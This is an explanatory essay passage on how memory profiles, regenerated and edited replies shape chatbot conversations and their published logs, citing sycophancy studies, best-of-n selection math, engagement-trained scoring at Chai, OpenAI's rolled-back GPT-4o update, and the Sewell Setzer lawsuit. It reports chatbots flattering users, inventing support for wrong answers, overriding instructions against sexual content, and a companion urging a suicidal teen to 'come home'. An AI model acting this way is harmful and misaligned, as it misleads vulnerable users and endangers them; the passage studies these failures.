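A user who repeatedly pastes in a personality probably wants it to continue, but may not have invented its details on their own. Earlier logs, if they survive, may show whether the user had already named the traits, whether the chatbot first raised the idea of preserving itself, and which phrases the user kept. In the case that Moore and colleagues describe, the user made the request and the chatbot wrote the first wording.

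### How much a memory profile changes the replies

A memory profile can involve a similar loop, since a model may write it from past conversations and a model reads it before replying. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how such profiles affect a model's tendency to disagree.

Researchers gave 38 students at US colleges a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and asked them to use it for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. The average student sent 90 messages. The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts as questions that any student might ask, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?"

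Five models answered the questions under four conditions: with no added context, with the student's real chat history, with unrelated conversations of about the same length, or with a profile that a model had distilled from the real history. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a 300-reply sample.

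| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

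The changes are in percentage points and come from a regression. Gemini cleared the person in 30% of its replies without a profile and in roughly three quarters with one, although the questions were the same and the forum had found against every original poster.

Three of the models became far more agreeable when given the profile than when given the full history it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be because the prompt accompanying the profile told the model to personalise its answer. Their design can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the profile's contents. Giving the model a stranger's profile for each student, with the same instruction, would show how much the contents matter. If the instruction causes most of the increase, the company is responsible for much of it, because on a commercial service the company decides how to present a user's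 memories to the model.

Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. After reading unrelated conversations, Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more. The Llama figures are uncertain because the model often answered with gibberish, and the researchers had to drop 55% of the unrelated contexts and 38% of the students' histories.

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either the history or the profile, so memory need not make a model more sycophantic. All five models are now at least a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors. The test was also mild, with questions about topics such as eating habits and travel, answers of at most 75 words, and no personas written by the students. It shows that a saved profile makes some models more likely to answer "you did nothing wrong", but it did not measure what a profile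 does over months to somebody whose saved memories include a delusion.

In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini had each written some explanations with the student's chat history in the context and some without. The history alone made no significant difference, but where a model could correctly infer a student's politics from it, the explanations moved towards those politics by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude for 45%. Unlike excusing a user, echoing their opinions requires the model to know what those opinions are. A tester who asks the same question from a fresh account, with no history or saved profile, could therefore get a more independent answer than the user did.

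## Regenerating replies until one fits

Regenerating a reply leaves the model's context unchanged, unlike custom instructions and saved memory, which alter it. The model draws again from the same range of possible replies, and the user chooses which one stays in the chat. A user can substantially change the direction of a conversation this way without typing anything.

### How soon a rare reply turns up

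Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are spying on him, and that in this context 5% of the model's replies would agree. Call this share p. A single reply fails to agree with probability 1 − p. If every new reply is an independent draw, n replies in a row all fail to agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them agrees is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 5% chance of agreeing with the user, the chance of getting at least one agreeing reply is 23% after 5 replies and 64% after 20. It first exceeds 50% at the 14th reply.

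The formula applies to kinds of reply, since the exact wording of a long reply almost never comes up twice. A broad kind, such as "agrees that something odd is going on", has a higher p than a narrow one, such as "names the neighbour responsible". A user with nothing particular in mind who regenerates until a reply appeals will usually stop soon, because any of several kinds would do.

The same arithmetic applies when a chatbot shows several replies at once. *The Effect of Multiple Replies for Natural Language Generation Chatbots* (2022) proposed this design so that users would be more likely to get a reply that fits. If a single reply fails to fit 60% of the time, five independent replies all fail only about 8% of the time.

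### Ten turns of choosing

The effect grows when a user does this turn after turn. Suppose that at each turn 20% of the model's replies are one step more intimate than the conversation so far, and the rest keep it where it is. A user who takes the first reply moves up one step in a fifth of the turns, while a user who draws several replies and keeps the most intimate moves up whenever at least one of them is a step up. The formula gives the probability of that happening at each turn.

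| Replies drawn at each turn | Chance that a turn goes one step up | Average steps in ten turns | Chance of five steps or more | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0 | 3% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 49% | 4.9 | 59% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 | 67% | 6.7 | 93% | 1 in 53 |

The model is the same in every row. A log in which all ten turns escalate would be nearly impossible if the user had kept the first reply each turn, but only uncommon if the user had picked the most intimate of five.

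Few people are likely to redraw at every turn. Someone who draws five replies at two of the ten turns and takes the first reply at the other eight averages 2.9 steps. The table also keeps the 20% fixed, but each accepted reply joins the context and can change the odds for the next one.

Choosing among regenerated replies pushes a conversation only towards what the user is choosing for. A user who keeps the funniest of five replies still averages two steps towards intimacy, unless the funny replies also tend to be the intimate ones. A user who always keeps the least intimate of five moves up a step only when all five replies are a step up, which happens about three times in 10,000 turns. Users can therefore also regenerate replies to hold back a character that keeps turning romantic, though they have to read the unwanted ones.

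### How much one choice can do

A user who picks one of n replies adds at most log₂ n bits of information to the conversation, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one of four replies adds at most 2 bits, and picking one of five adds at most about 2.3. A word chosen from 1,000 equally likely words carries about 10 bits, so ten picks among five replies add at most about as much information as typing two or three such words.

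Picking among n replies can make any given kind of reply at most n times as likely. If one reply in 10,000 is of some dangerous kind, a user who generates five replies hoping for that kind has at most a 5 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. These factors multiply over a conversation, so ten picks among five could make a particular ten-turn path up to 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) times as likely. In the table, picking from five makes ten steps out of ten roughly 180,000 times as likely.

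AI companies use the same procedure automatically, under the name best-of-n. A program draws n replies, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how far this moves a model from its ordinary behaviour. Their measure, the KL divergence, takes each reply that selection might keep, asks how many times likelier selection made it, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. Other researchers had used the formula

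log n − (n − 1)/n

as though it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper limit. The logarithm here is the natural one, which gives the answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. For five draws the formula gives 0.81 nats, or 1.2 bits, about half of the 2.3-bit ceiling on a single pick.

The formula is nearly accurate when each individual reply is so improbable that the same one hardly ever appears twice. This is true of long chat replies, provided the user has fine-grained tastes and prefers some intimate replies to others. The formula overstates the shift when the user sorts replies into only a few groups. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one of them. The shift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the judge takes, while the formula grows without limit. In the intimacy example, a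 user who draws five replies and cares only whether a reply is a step up shifts the model by 0.52 nats.

They also show that the best of n replies beats a fresh single reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 83% for five replies. So at least one time in six, a sixth reply would suit the user as well as or better than the one they kept from the first five.

### The model has to offer it first

A user can only pick from the replies the model produces. If the chance p of getting a fitting reply on each draw is zero, redrawing can't help, and if p is one in a million, a user who draws 20 replies has a 0.002% chance of getting one that fits. The company has far more control over p than any user does because it trains the model and filters its replies. It also controls the number of draws, n, as Character.AI does with its daily limit on swipes.

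The defence that a user "kept regenerating until he got it" is weaker than it sounds, because a company that relies on the number of redraws also tells the court or the public roughly how common the reply was. If he got it on the sixth draw, the best single guess is that the model gives such a reply about one time in six, though one case is weak evidence for a rate.

Rare replies also reach people who never regenerate. If a million users send similar messages and take the first reply, about a hundred of them will get a kind of reply that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing.

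The user still has some influence on p, because p depends on the context and the user wrote part of it. A model might agree that the neighbours are spying 5% of the time after forty frightened messages, and almost never when the user asks with no earlier conversation.

### When a new reply is not a fresh draw

The formula assumes that each reply is generated independently from the same context. Ordinary regeneration seems to work this way on ChatGPT. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is 'regenerate response' a clean slate*, a user concluded from tests that the rejected reply is not kept in the context, though OpenAI may have changed the feature since.

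The assumption does not hold for some other tools. SillyTavern has a "reroll" function, available with some models, that keeps the opening of a reply and regenerates the rest. The user can also swap a single word for one of the alternatives that the program lists, and the model continues from there. In the earlier example, 10% of replies to "I had an awful day" open with "Again". If 80% of those replies are sarcastic and no others are, ordinary regeneration produces sarcasm 8% of the time. A user who fixes the first word as "Again", and so writes part of the reply, gets sarcasm 80% of the time.

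*Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied a chat service that sometimes returned a stored, word-for-word copy of an earlier answer. If a service did this when a user pressed regenerate, the user's second attempt would not produce a new sample from the model.

Asking again in a new message is different in a more important way, because the first answer stays in view. Suppose the model refuses something and the user asks again. The model now reads the request, its refusal and the second request, and the chance that it complies may go either way. It may fall, because the refusal sets a pattern for the model to continue, or it may rise, because the user has added a reason or changed the wording. With a different chance at each attempt, the probability of at least one success in three is

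1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If the chances of getting a fitting reply on three successive requests are 5%, 2% and 1%, the total chance is 8%. If they are 5%, 15% and 30%, it is 43%. Three independent redraws at 5% each would give 14%. Sophie Rottenberg got her note at the third request, so her case needs the second formula, but people outside OpenAI can't easily find out p₂ and p₃, the chances on the second and third requests.

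More of the result may come from the user when they ask again than when they regenerate, because asking again may persuade the model, while regenerating adds no argument and relies on chance. But a model that gives way with its own refusal in the context has failed to hold its position, which a model replying to a single request never had to do.

### Choosing agreeable replies can distort belief

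People who regenerate replies until the chatbot agrees with them may end up believing the reply they selected. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study a closely related problem, in which the chatbot rather than the user selects the replies.

Their simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. In the model's world they are safe. Each round has four steps:

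1. The user voices an opinion. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence.

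An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They classed a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

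An impartial chatbot almost never produced a spiral. One that was always sycophantic produced a spiral half the time, because the facts it gave carried no information and the user became more confident in whichever view they had first leaned toward. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that made up facts at random produced fewer spirals than one that made them up to please the user.

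The next chatbot, a "factual sycophant", could not invent facts. It could only choose which true one to report, and it always chose the more agreeable one. Spirals became rarer, but their number still rose as sycophancy increased.

By choosing among regenerated replies, a user can get the same result from a neutral chatbot as from a factual sycophant. Suppose the chatbot reports a random true fact each time, and the user regenerates once and keeps whichever fact better supports what they have just said. Chandra and colleagues don't model this user, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. A user who takes the first reply gets a misleading fact 40% of the time. Keeping the better of two replies raises this to 64% if the user has just voiced the false view, but lowers it to 16% if they have just voiced the true view, because both facts would have to be misleading.

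The outcome then depends on how often the user voices each view. Up to about 71% confidence in the falsehood, most of the facts the user keeps match the overall evidence and lower that confidence. Above 71%, most of them are misleading, and each round tends to make the user surer of the falsehood. If the user keeps the best of five facts instead of two, the threshold drops to about 54%. Someone only slightly inclined to believe the falsehood would then tend to become surer of it, even though the chatbot is neutral and every fact is true.

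All of this holds only if the user treats the kept reply as if it were the only one. Someone who rejects four replies and keeps the fifth has seen five pieces of evidence, and a careful reasoner would count all of them. People might not, because a rejected reply can look like a malfunction and disappears from the screen. *The Effect of Multiple Replies* hypothesised that people attend to the replies that fit and ignore the rest, though the hypothesis was about replies that appear together.

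Knowing about the problem protects users only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who suspects that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how much. This user spiralled much less often, and a chatbot that was sycophantic most of the time did less damage than a moderately sycophantic one because it was easier to detect. But with a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true things, the risk still rose with sycophancy, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions. Chandra and colleagues cite two real people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and continued to spiral anyway. A user who regenerates replies has a better chance of noticing the selection, since they press the button themselves.

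These simulations model an ideally rational user asking a two-sided question, so they show that the mechanism can work but give little evidence of how often it does. Some real users also try to avoid being flattered or simply agreed with. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, phrased questions neutrally to avoid hinting at the answer they wanted, or skipped the flattering parts of a reply. If such people regenerate a reply, they may well be looking for one that disagrees with them.

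### How often people ask for another reply

Nobody has published a good figure for how often people regenerate replies. *Large Language Lovers* listed it in its survey among eight ways of steering a companion. The list came from online discussions, so the practice is at least familiar to people with AI partners. The companion app Chai has defined a "retry rate", the share of the chatbot's replies that users regenerate at least once, but its 2023 paper on the subject gives only changes in that rate.

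There are better figures for people who ask again by typing. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users repeated a prompt without adding anything in 4.77% of messages, and tried again with a correction, clarification or other feedback in another 26.51%. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

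Users who typed the same prompt again left the old reply in the context, so they were not strictly regenerating it. WildChat's users also got a free service in exchange for sharing their logs with researchers, and their conversations averaged only 2.54 turns. People in long romances with a companion chatbot could behave quite differently.

The classification is also shaky. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand and then gave the same task to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the one Jin and colleagues used. GPT-4o mini classified 55% of the messages correctly as praise, complaint or neither.

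Liu, Zhang and Choi's larger finding is that feedback is a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in examples they read, users praised the model for not refusing an improper request. Some users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, seemed to encourage the model to do something harmful. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, so they explain only a little of the dissatisfaction. The researchers also found that training a model towards praised replies and away from criticised ones can make it worse.

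Regenerated replies are even harder to interpret, because the user gives no reason for rejecting the first one. On a companion service, one user may regenerate a reply because it was too sexual and another because it was too tame. Others may have found it dull, or wanted to see what else the character would do. The company's records show the same click in each case, so someone would have to compare the reply the user dropped with the one they kept to tell these reasons apart.

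Researchers who test chatbots with simulated users will see less regenerating than happens in reality. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had language models play the user in tasks taken from 1,000 real conversations. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users and were easier to satisfy. If a simulated user is content with the first reply, a safety tester sees only that reply and not what a dissatisfied person would eventually get.

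### Other users' choices in the default model

The company sets p and the user acts on it, but companies set p partly by learning from what earlier users chose.

In 2023, Chai openly used its users' behaviour to label training data for a model that is now very old. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company labelled a reply as not engaging if the user regenerated it and as engaging if the user let it stand. Another set of labels depended on whether the user carried on chatting. This cost far less than paying people to rate replies, and the company had 50 million partial conversations to work with.

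Irvine and colleagues used the labels to train a small scoring model. For every message, the chatbot then wrote four replies, the scoring model rated them, and the user saw the highest-rated one. They tried three versions on separate groups of at least 10,000 new users and compared each with the same chatbot without scoring.

| What the scoring model learned to predict | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active after 30 days |
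|---|---|---|
| The user carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so +24.7% might mean a rise from 10% of users to about 12.5%. Learning from regenerated replies hardly lengthened conversations, but it increased the share of users who came back a month later more than the other signal did. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a commercial reason to study which replies they discard.

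Chai showed each user the best of four replies, as judged by a scoring model built from other users' rejections, so those rejections shaped the replies even of people who never regenerated one. If the scoring model always chose a more intimate reply when one was available, a chatbot that wrote replies a step more intimate 20% of the time would show them 59% of the time, by the formula above. A user who then drew three replies would be choosing among the best from three sets of four, or twelve replies in all. Irvine and colleagues measured engagement, so their results don't show what kinds of reply the scoring favoured.

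A more conspicuous example came on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

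A second OpenAI post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, described the training. The update had added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy, so the thumbs data was probably only part of the cause.

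Users' choices also helped the update get past the company's checks. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new model on a small share of users and looks at thumbs ratings, usage patterns and the combined results of many side-by-side comparisons, in each of which a user picks between two generated replies. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model was slightly "off", but the good results from users persuaded the company to launch it.

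In its posts, OpenAI mentions thumbs ratings, comparisons and usage patterns, but doesn't say that it trained on regenerated replies. The result is similar for the person in the chat. Someone who first opened ChatGPT on April 27, with no custom instructions or memory, and took every first reply would have got flattering replies. The encouragement for this flattery came partly from strangers who clicked thumbs-up on other conversations, and from the company's decision about how much those clicks should count, though a reader of the log might easily suppose that it came from the user.

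Researchers have since tried to learn more from users than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating conveys. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise each WildChat user's preferences from their past conversations. For each new request, they generated 64 replies, had a scoring model rate them against that summary, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to prefer the highest-rated reply to the lowest. In a second method, they had a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies in response to users' complaints, such as a request for more detail, and trained on the improved replies. Both methods did better than the tested alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions.

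The scoring model in the first method selects from 64 replies, as a patient user could with a regenerate button, and training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely on the first attempt. Most of the preferences were harmless, such as expert detail, but some users liked role-play with recurring characters. If a company trained a companion chatbot this way, a user who had spent months choosing the more intimate reply might start getting such replies without regenerating. However, Jin and colleagues found that they had to filter out low-quality data for the training to work.

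Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, defend this kind of learning against the claim that feedback is mostly noise. They had models revise replies that real users had complained about, with and without showing them the complaint. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, and the weaker model in 53% and 26%. They argue that earlier researchers missed the benefit because they used language models as judges, which often preferred the reply that had not fixed the problem.

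Feedback on a reply may reflect one user's preferences rather than everyone's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check whether each complaint would apply to everybody who asked the same question, and it classified 47.9% as general in this way. The rest included complaints like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later objected that it should be vegan. The researchers excluded such complaints because a model that learned from them would start giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

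## Edited replies and their effect on what comes next

A user who edits a reply can put a line into the chat that the model would never have produced, while regenerating only lets them choose among replies the model wrote. A rewritten sentence of twelve words can add about 120 bits of information to the conversation, while choosing among five replies adds at most 2.3 bits.

### From the edit to the next reply

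Suppose a user tells a companion character that she is going out with friends, and the model replies, "You always leave me." She changes this to "Have fun, and tell me about it tomorrow," and the service stores her version in place of the model's. When she types "I'm back" the next evening, the service includes her sentence in the context under the character's name, and the model continues from there. Her edit might lower the chance of a jealous reply from 30% to 5% (these figures are invented).

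The model generates each reply from the context alone, so the same words under the character's name have the same effect whether the model or the user wrote them. A service could add a note to the context that the user changed the line. It is unclear whether Character.AI's on-screen "edited" label reaches the model.

An edit can keep affecting a conversation after the edited line is gone. Each reply that follows the cheerful sentence joins the context, and later replies build on it. In a long chat, the service may eventually drop her sentence but keep the cheerful replies it led to, all of them unlabeled.

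ChatGPT lets users edit only their own messages. Each edit starts a new branch of the conversation, and every message in the log still appears under the name of whoever wrote it. Character.AI, Caveduck and SillyTavern let users edit the chatbot's replies, so the log can show a user's words under the chatbot's name.

If a service lets a user edit an old reply without changing the rest of the chat, the later messages still respond to the original wording. A reader who sees a shocking line followed by a calm reply might think the model had accepted text that was never in its input. The label alone isn't enough to prevent this mistake, because the reader also needs to know when the user made the change.

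### Why users rewrite replies

Much editing is routine. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 posts from Character.AI's Reddit community. One poster advised editing a reply slightly towards what you want, because the next one should then be closer to it. Another said the only fix they knew for illogical replies was swiping for new ones, deleting messages and editing words out until the chatbot caught on. One character kept calling a user "she", and the user had to correct the word every time. This suggests that edits have limits, since the corrections did not remove whatever made the model write "she".

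Ma and colleagues did not count how many people edit replies. They found 1,441 posts about getting a chatbot to portray its character properly, but that count includes posts about writing definitions and sample dialogue. Users who make replies more explicit may be less willing to post about it. In 552 posts, people worried about the shame of someone seeing their chats.

Other users edit to stop a chatbot from insulting them. For *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experienced users of AI companions who had tried to correct sexist, racist or otherwise demeaning remarks. Six of them regenerated the reply or rewrote it, sometimes as an apology in the companion's name. One described rewriting as giving the AI a good example, which it would gradually imitate. A reader of a published log could easily take such an apology as evidence that the model had recognised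 its mistake.

Participants in the study by Fan and colleagues said that regenerating, rewriting or deleting did not always solve the problem. Two who had deleted the offending part of a chat found that the remarks came back. Participants generally thought that reasoning patiently with the companion worked for longer. This may be partly because an argument keeps the complaint, the apology and the promise to do better in the context for later replies to follow, whereas deletion leaves no record of the remark. The study recorded users' impressions over a short period and did not measure how long any fix lasted.

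People can also write a companion's part without editing anything. One participant in the study added a stage direction in parentheses to their own message, describing the companion looking confused and beginning to realise its mistake. A Character.AI user quoted by Ma and colleagues takes control of a character's actions when it dawdles over something obvious, such as eating a steak. These lines appear under the user's name without an "edited" label, but they give the model an account of what its character has just done.

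Deleted messages can also mislead a reader. Another user in Ma and colleagues' data tells a character to stop doing something, then deletes the instruction so that the story reads smoothly, which makes the character appear to change course by itself.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

Even in an unedited reply, a model's first words can commit it to a position. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number was prime. The models usually began with yes or no, and after a wrong start they often made false claims to support it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models often had the knowledge to reject claims they had just made. Both models are now very old, and models that reason before answering are probably less prone to this.

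A user can commit a model to a position by editing its replies. If a man who fears his neighbours changes the chatbot's reply to "I believe you, they are watching the house", the next reply has to continue a conversation in which the chatbot has already agreed with him. The model can still disagree, but only by contradicting the edited reply.

One participant in Fan and colleagues' study estimated that the character's introduction and opening lines determined about 80% of its personality at first and the conversation 20%, and that these shares reversed after many gentle exchanges. The percentages are a guess, but the same user said that some of the demeaning remarks returned in a chat with the character from a new account, as one would expect if the gentleness came from the earlier messages. This is consistent with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' scripted conversations, in which a long run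 of ordinary questions weakened the character.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models could tell that somebody else had written one of their lines. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer to a question and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The most capable models tended to call it an accident. Lindsey repeated the test, this time adding the internal pattern associated with the word to the model's activity just before the answer. This made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it.

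The models therefore seem to have some way to check whether a word matches what they were preparing to say, but the ability is unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Edits in a companion chat should be harder for a model to detect than Lindsey's planted word, "bread". A user who rewrites a lover's line usually writes something a lover might say, so the edit clashes less with what the model would have written. Lindsey also asked the model directly, whereas a roleplay gives it no reason to check. The service's records are much better evidence of who wrote a disputed line than the chatbot's own answer, because a model can claim a planted word as its own.

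### The edits in Sewell Setzer's chats

After Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the company's head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, told CBS News that its own investigation had confirmed "a number of instances" in which her son rewrote replies to make them explicit. He concluded that "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character".

This claim is narrow. Ruoti gave no number, did not identify the replies, and did not deny that the model had written other, less graphic sexual messages to a 14-year-old. The statement did not cover the conversations about suicide or about "coming home" to the character.

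Garcia's lawyers had already raised the edits when they filed the suit. Some replies in the conversations they could open were labeled "edited." They could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful, and they believed that Character.AI had the originals or ought to have them. As far as they knew, the screenshots in the complaint were unedited except where the label appeared.

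Ruoti's claim implies that the company has the original replies, because it could hardly know that a user made a reply explicit without knowing what the reply was before. The originals matter because "rewrote to make explicit" could describe several kinds of edit. Sewell might have added detail to a reply that was already sexual, in which case the model had set the direction. He might have turned an innocent reply into a sexual one, in which case he changed the direction himself. He might also have finished a reply that the company's filter had cut short.

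The published chats include sexual approaches that seem to have come from the model. The Independent quotes an exchange in which Sewell gives his age as 14, and the Daenerys character comments on his youth and makes an advance. After a more graphic message, Character.AI displayed a notice that its AI sometimes generates replies that break the company's guidelines, and the chat continued. The notice suggests that the model produced text that the company's filter rejected.

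Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, describes an earlier chat in which a teacher character brought up "discipline" before the scene became sexual. Barron quotes from the recovered chats at length but does not mention edits, so readers can't tell from the article who wrote any particular line.

Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain also had evidence of how the model behaved without edits. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), she said the legal team had created characters with explicit instructions not to kiss or engage in sexual activity, and the model overrode those instructions within minutes. Jain was arguing one side of a lawsuit and did not say how often this happened, but her account matches complaints from users whose innocent characters turned sexual.

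Police found the last exchange on Sewell's phone, and Jain said the lawyers knew of it only through the police report. The character asked him to come home as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he told it he could come home right now, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Ruoti's claim does not cover this exchange, because nothing in it is sexually graphic, and neither Barron nor Jain mentions any edit to it.

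According to Barron, Sewell began to talk about coming home to the character in late 2023, and its replies urged him to hurry. The replies discouraged him when he wrote plainly about killing himself, but encouraged him when he wrote about coming to the character. His wording clearly affected the replies, but any user's wording does, and typing a message is different from rewriting the chatbot's answer.

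Ruoti's claim rests on the company's own investigation, and no independent examination of the edits is public. Garcia recovered some of the chats by resetting her son's password. Her lawyers later reviewed what he had written in the minutes before his death, but she told a Senate subcommittee that she was not allowed to read it because the company called it a trade secret (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). A trial might have tested Ruoti's claim, but Character.AI settled all the families' claims, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026).

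Edits do not seem to be an issue in a separate suit that the parents of two young Texas users filed in December 2024. Their lawyers said that none of the chat logs cited in the suit had been edited, Michigan Public reported. In one log, a chatbot told a 17-year-old who had complained about screen-time limits that it was sometimes unsurprised when children killed their parents.

### What one edit can explain

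When a user edits a model's reply, the edited text isn't evidence of what the model tends to write, but its next reply is evidence of how it responds to such text. Suppose a user changes the model's friendly remark into a declaration of love. If the model then says that it loves them too, the edit explains most of that reply. If it instead says that they should stop seeing their friends, that demand came from the model, although the edit probably made it more likely.

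The effect on later turns depends on where the chat was heading anyway. Suppose that a chat stays romantic once it has become so, and that without any edit a friendly chat has a fixed chance b of turning romantic at each turn. The formula for redrawn replies then also gives the chance that the chat turns romantic by itself within k turns:

1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

| Chance of turning romantic at each turn (b) | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 50 turns |
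|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |

If the model turns friendly chats romantic once in a thousand replies, an edit that starts a romance almost certainly explains why the chat is romantic 50 turns later. If the model does so once in ten replies, the chat would almost certainly have turned romantic by then without the edit, which mostly affected when it happened. A company that blames an edit for everything after it is therefore assuming that this rate is low. The company can estimate the rate from unedited chats, but outsiders mostly can't.

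In real conversations, a romance can cool, and the value of b changes with every message. Users who rewrite a reply every few turns have far more influence than the table shows. When a user keeps toning replies down, the model would have gone further without those edits than the log shows.

An edit cannot explain what came before it, such as the replies that drew a user into a sexual roleplay. It also has no direct effect on a different chat unless saved memory or a pinned message carries it over. This matters in Sewell's case because he talked to several characters, and the word "edited" appeared in only some of the conversations that his mother's lawyers could open. Linking his edits to the last exchange would require showing that he made them in that chat and that the model was still receiving the edited text or replies influenced by it. Even then, edits that made a love scene more graphic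 would explain the character's affection better than its encouragement to come home, which had been part of the story for months.

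## What published transcripts leave out

Most people who read a harmful chat know less about it than Megan Garcia's lawyers, who at least had the label "edited". They see a few lines in a news story or follow a link, and they judge who steered the conversation without seeing the instructions, discarded replies and earlier chats behind it.

### Four kinds of record

A screenshot shows only the part of a chat that fitted on the screen and wasn't cropped out. It rarely includes the settings, and it usually doesn't show whether the user kept the model's first reply or a regenerated one. Screenshots are also easy to fake.

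A shared link is harder to fake because the company hosts the page. ChatGPT's users cannot rewrite its replies, so the replies on the page are the model's own words. But a user can share a single reply without the chat around it, and a link from a personal account does not include later messages unless the user updates it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A shared link also omits the user's custom instructions and, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list that ChatGPT can display of the past chats, saved memories and files behind a personalised reply.

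Someone who followed a link to the reply about the quarrel with the sister could not tell that the user had once asked ChatGPT to take their side. In an undated post in the OpenAI forum thread *Bug when editing the first prompt in a continued conversation*, a user mentions a warning on shared chats that had custom instructions. Viewers would learn from the warning that instructions exist, but not what they are. Anthropic says that shared chats with its chatbot Claude also leave out any files the user attached, and a file can contain an entire persona.

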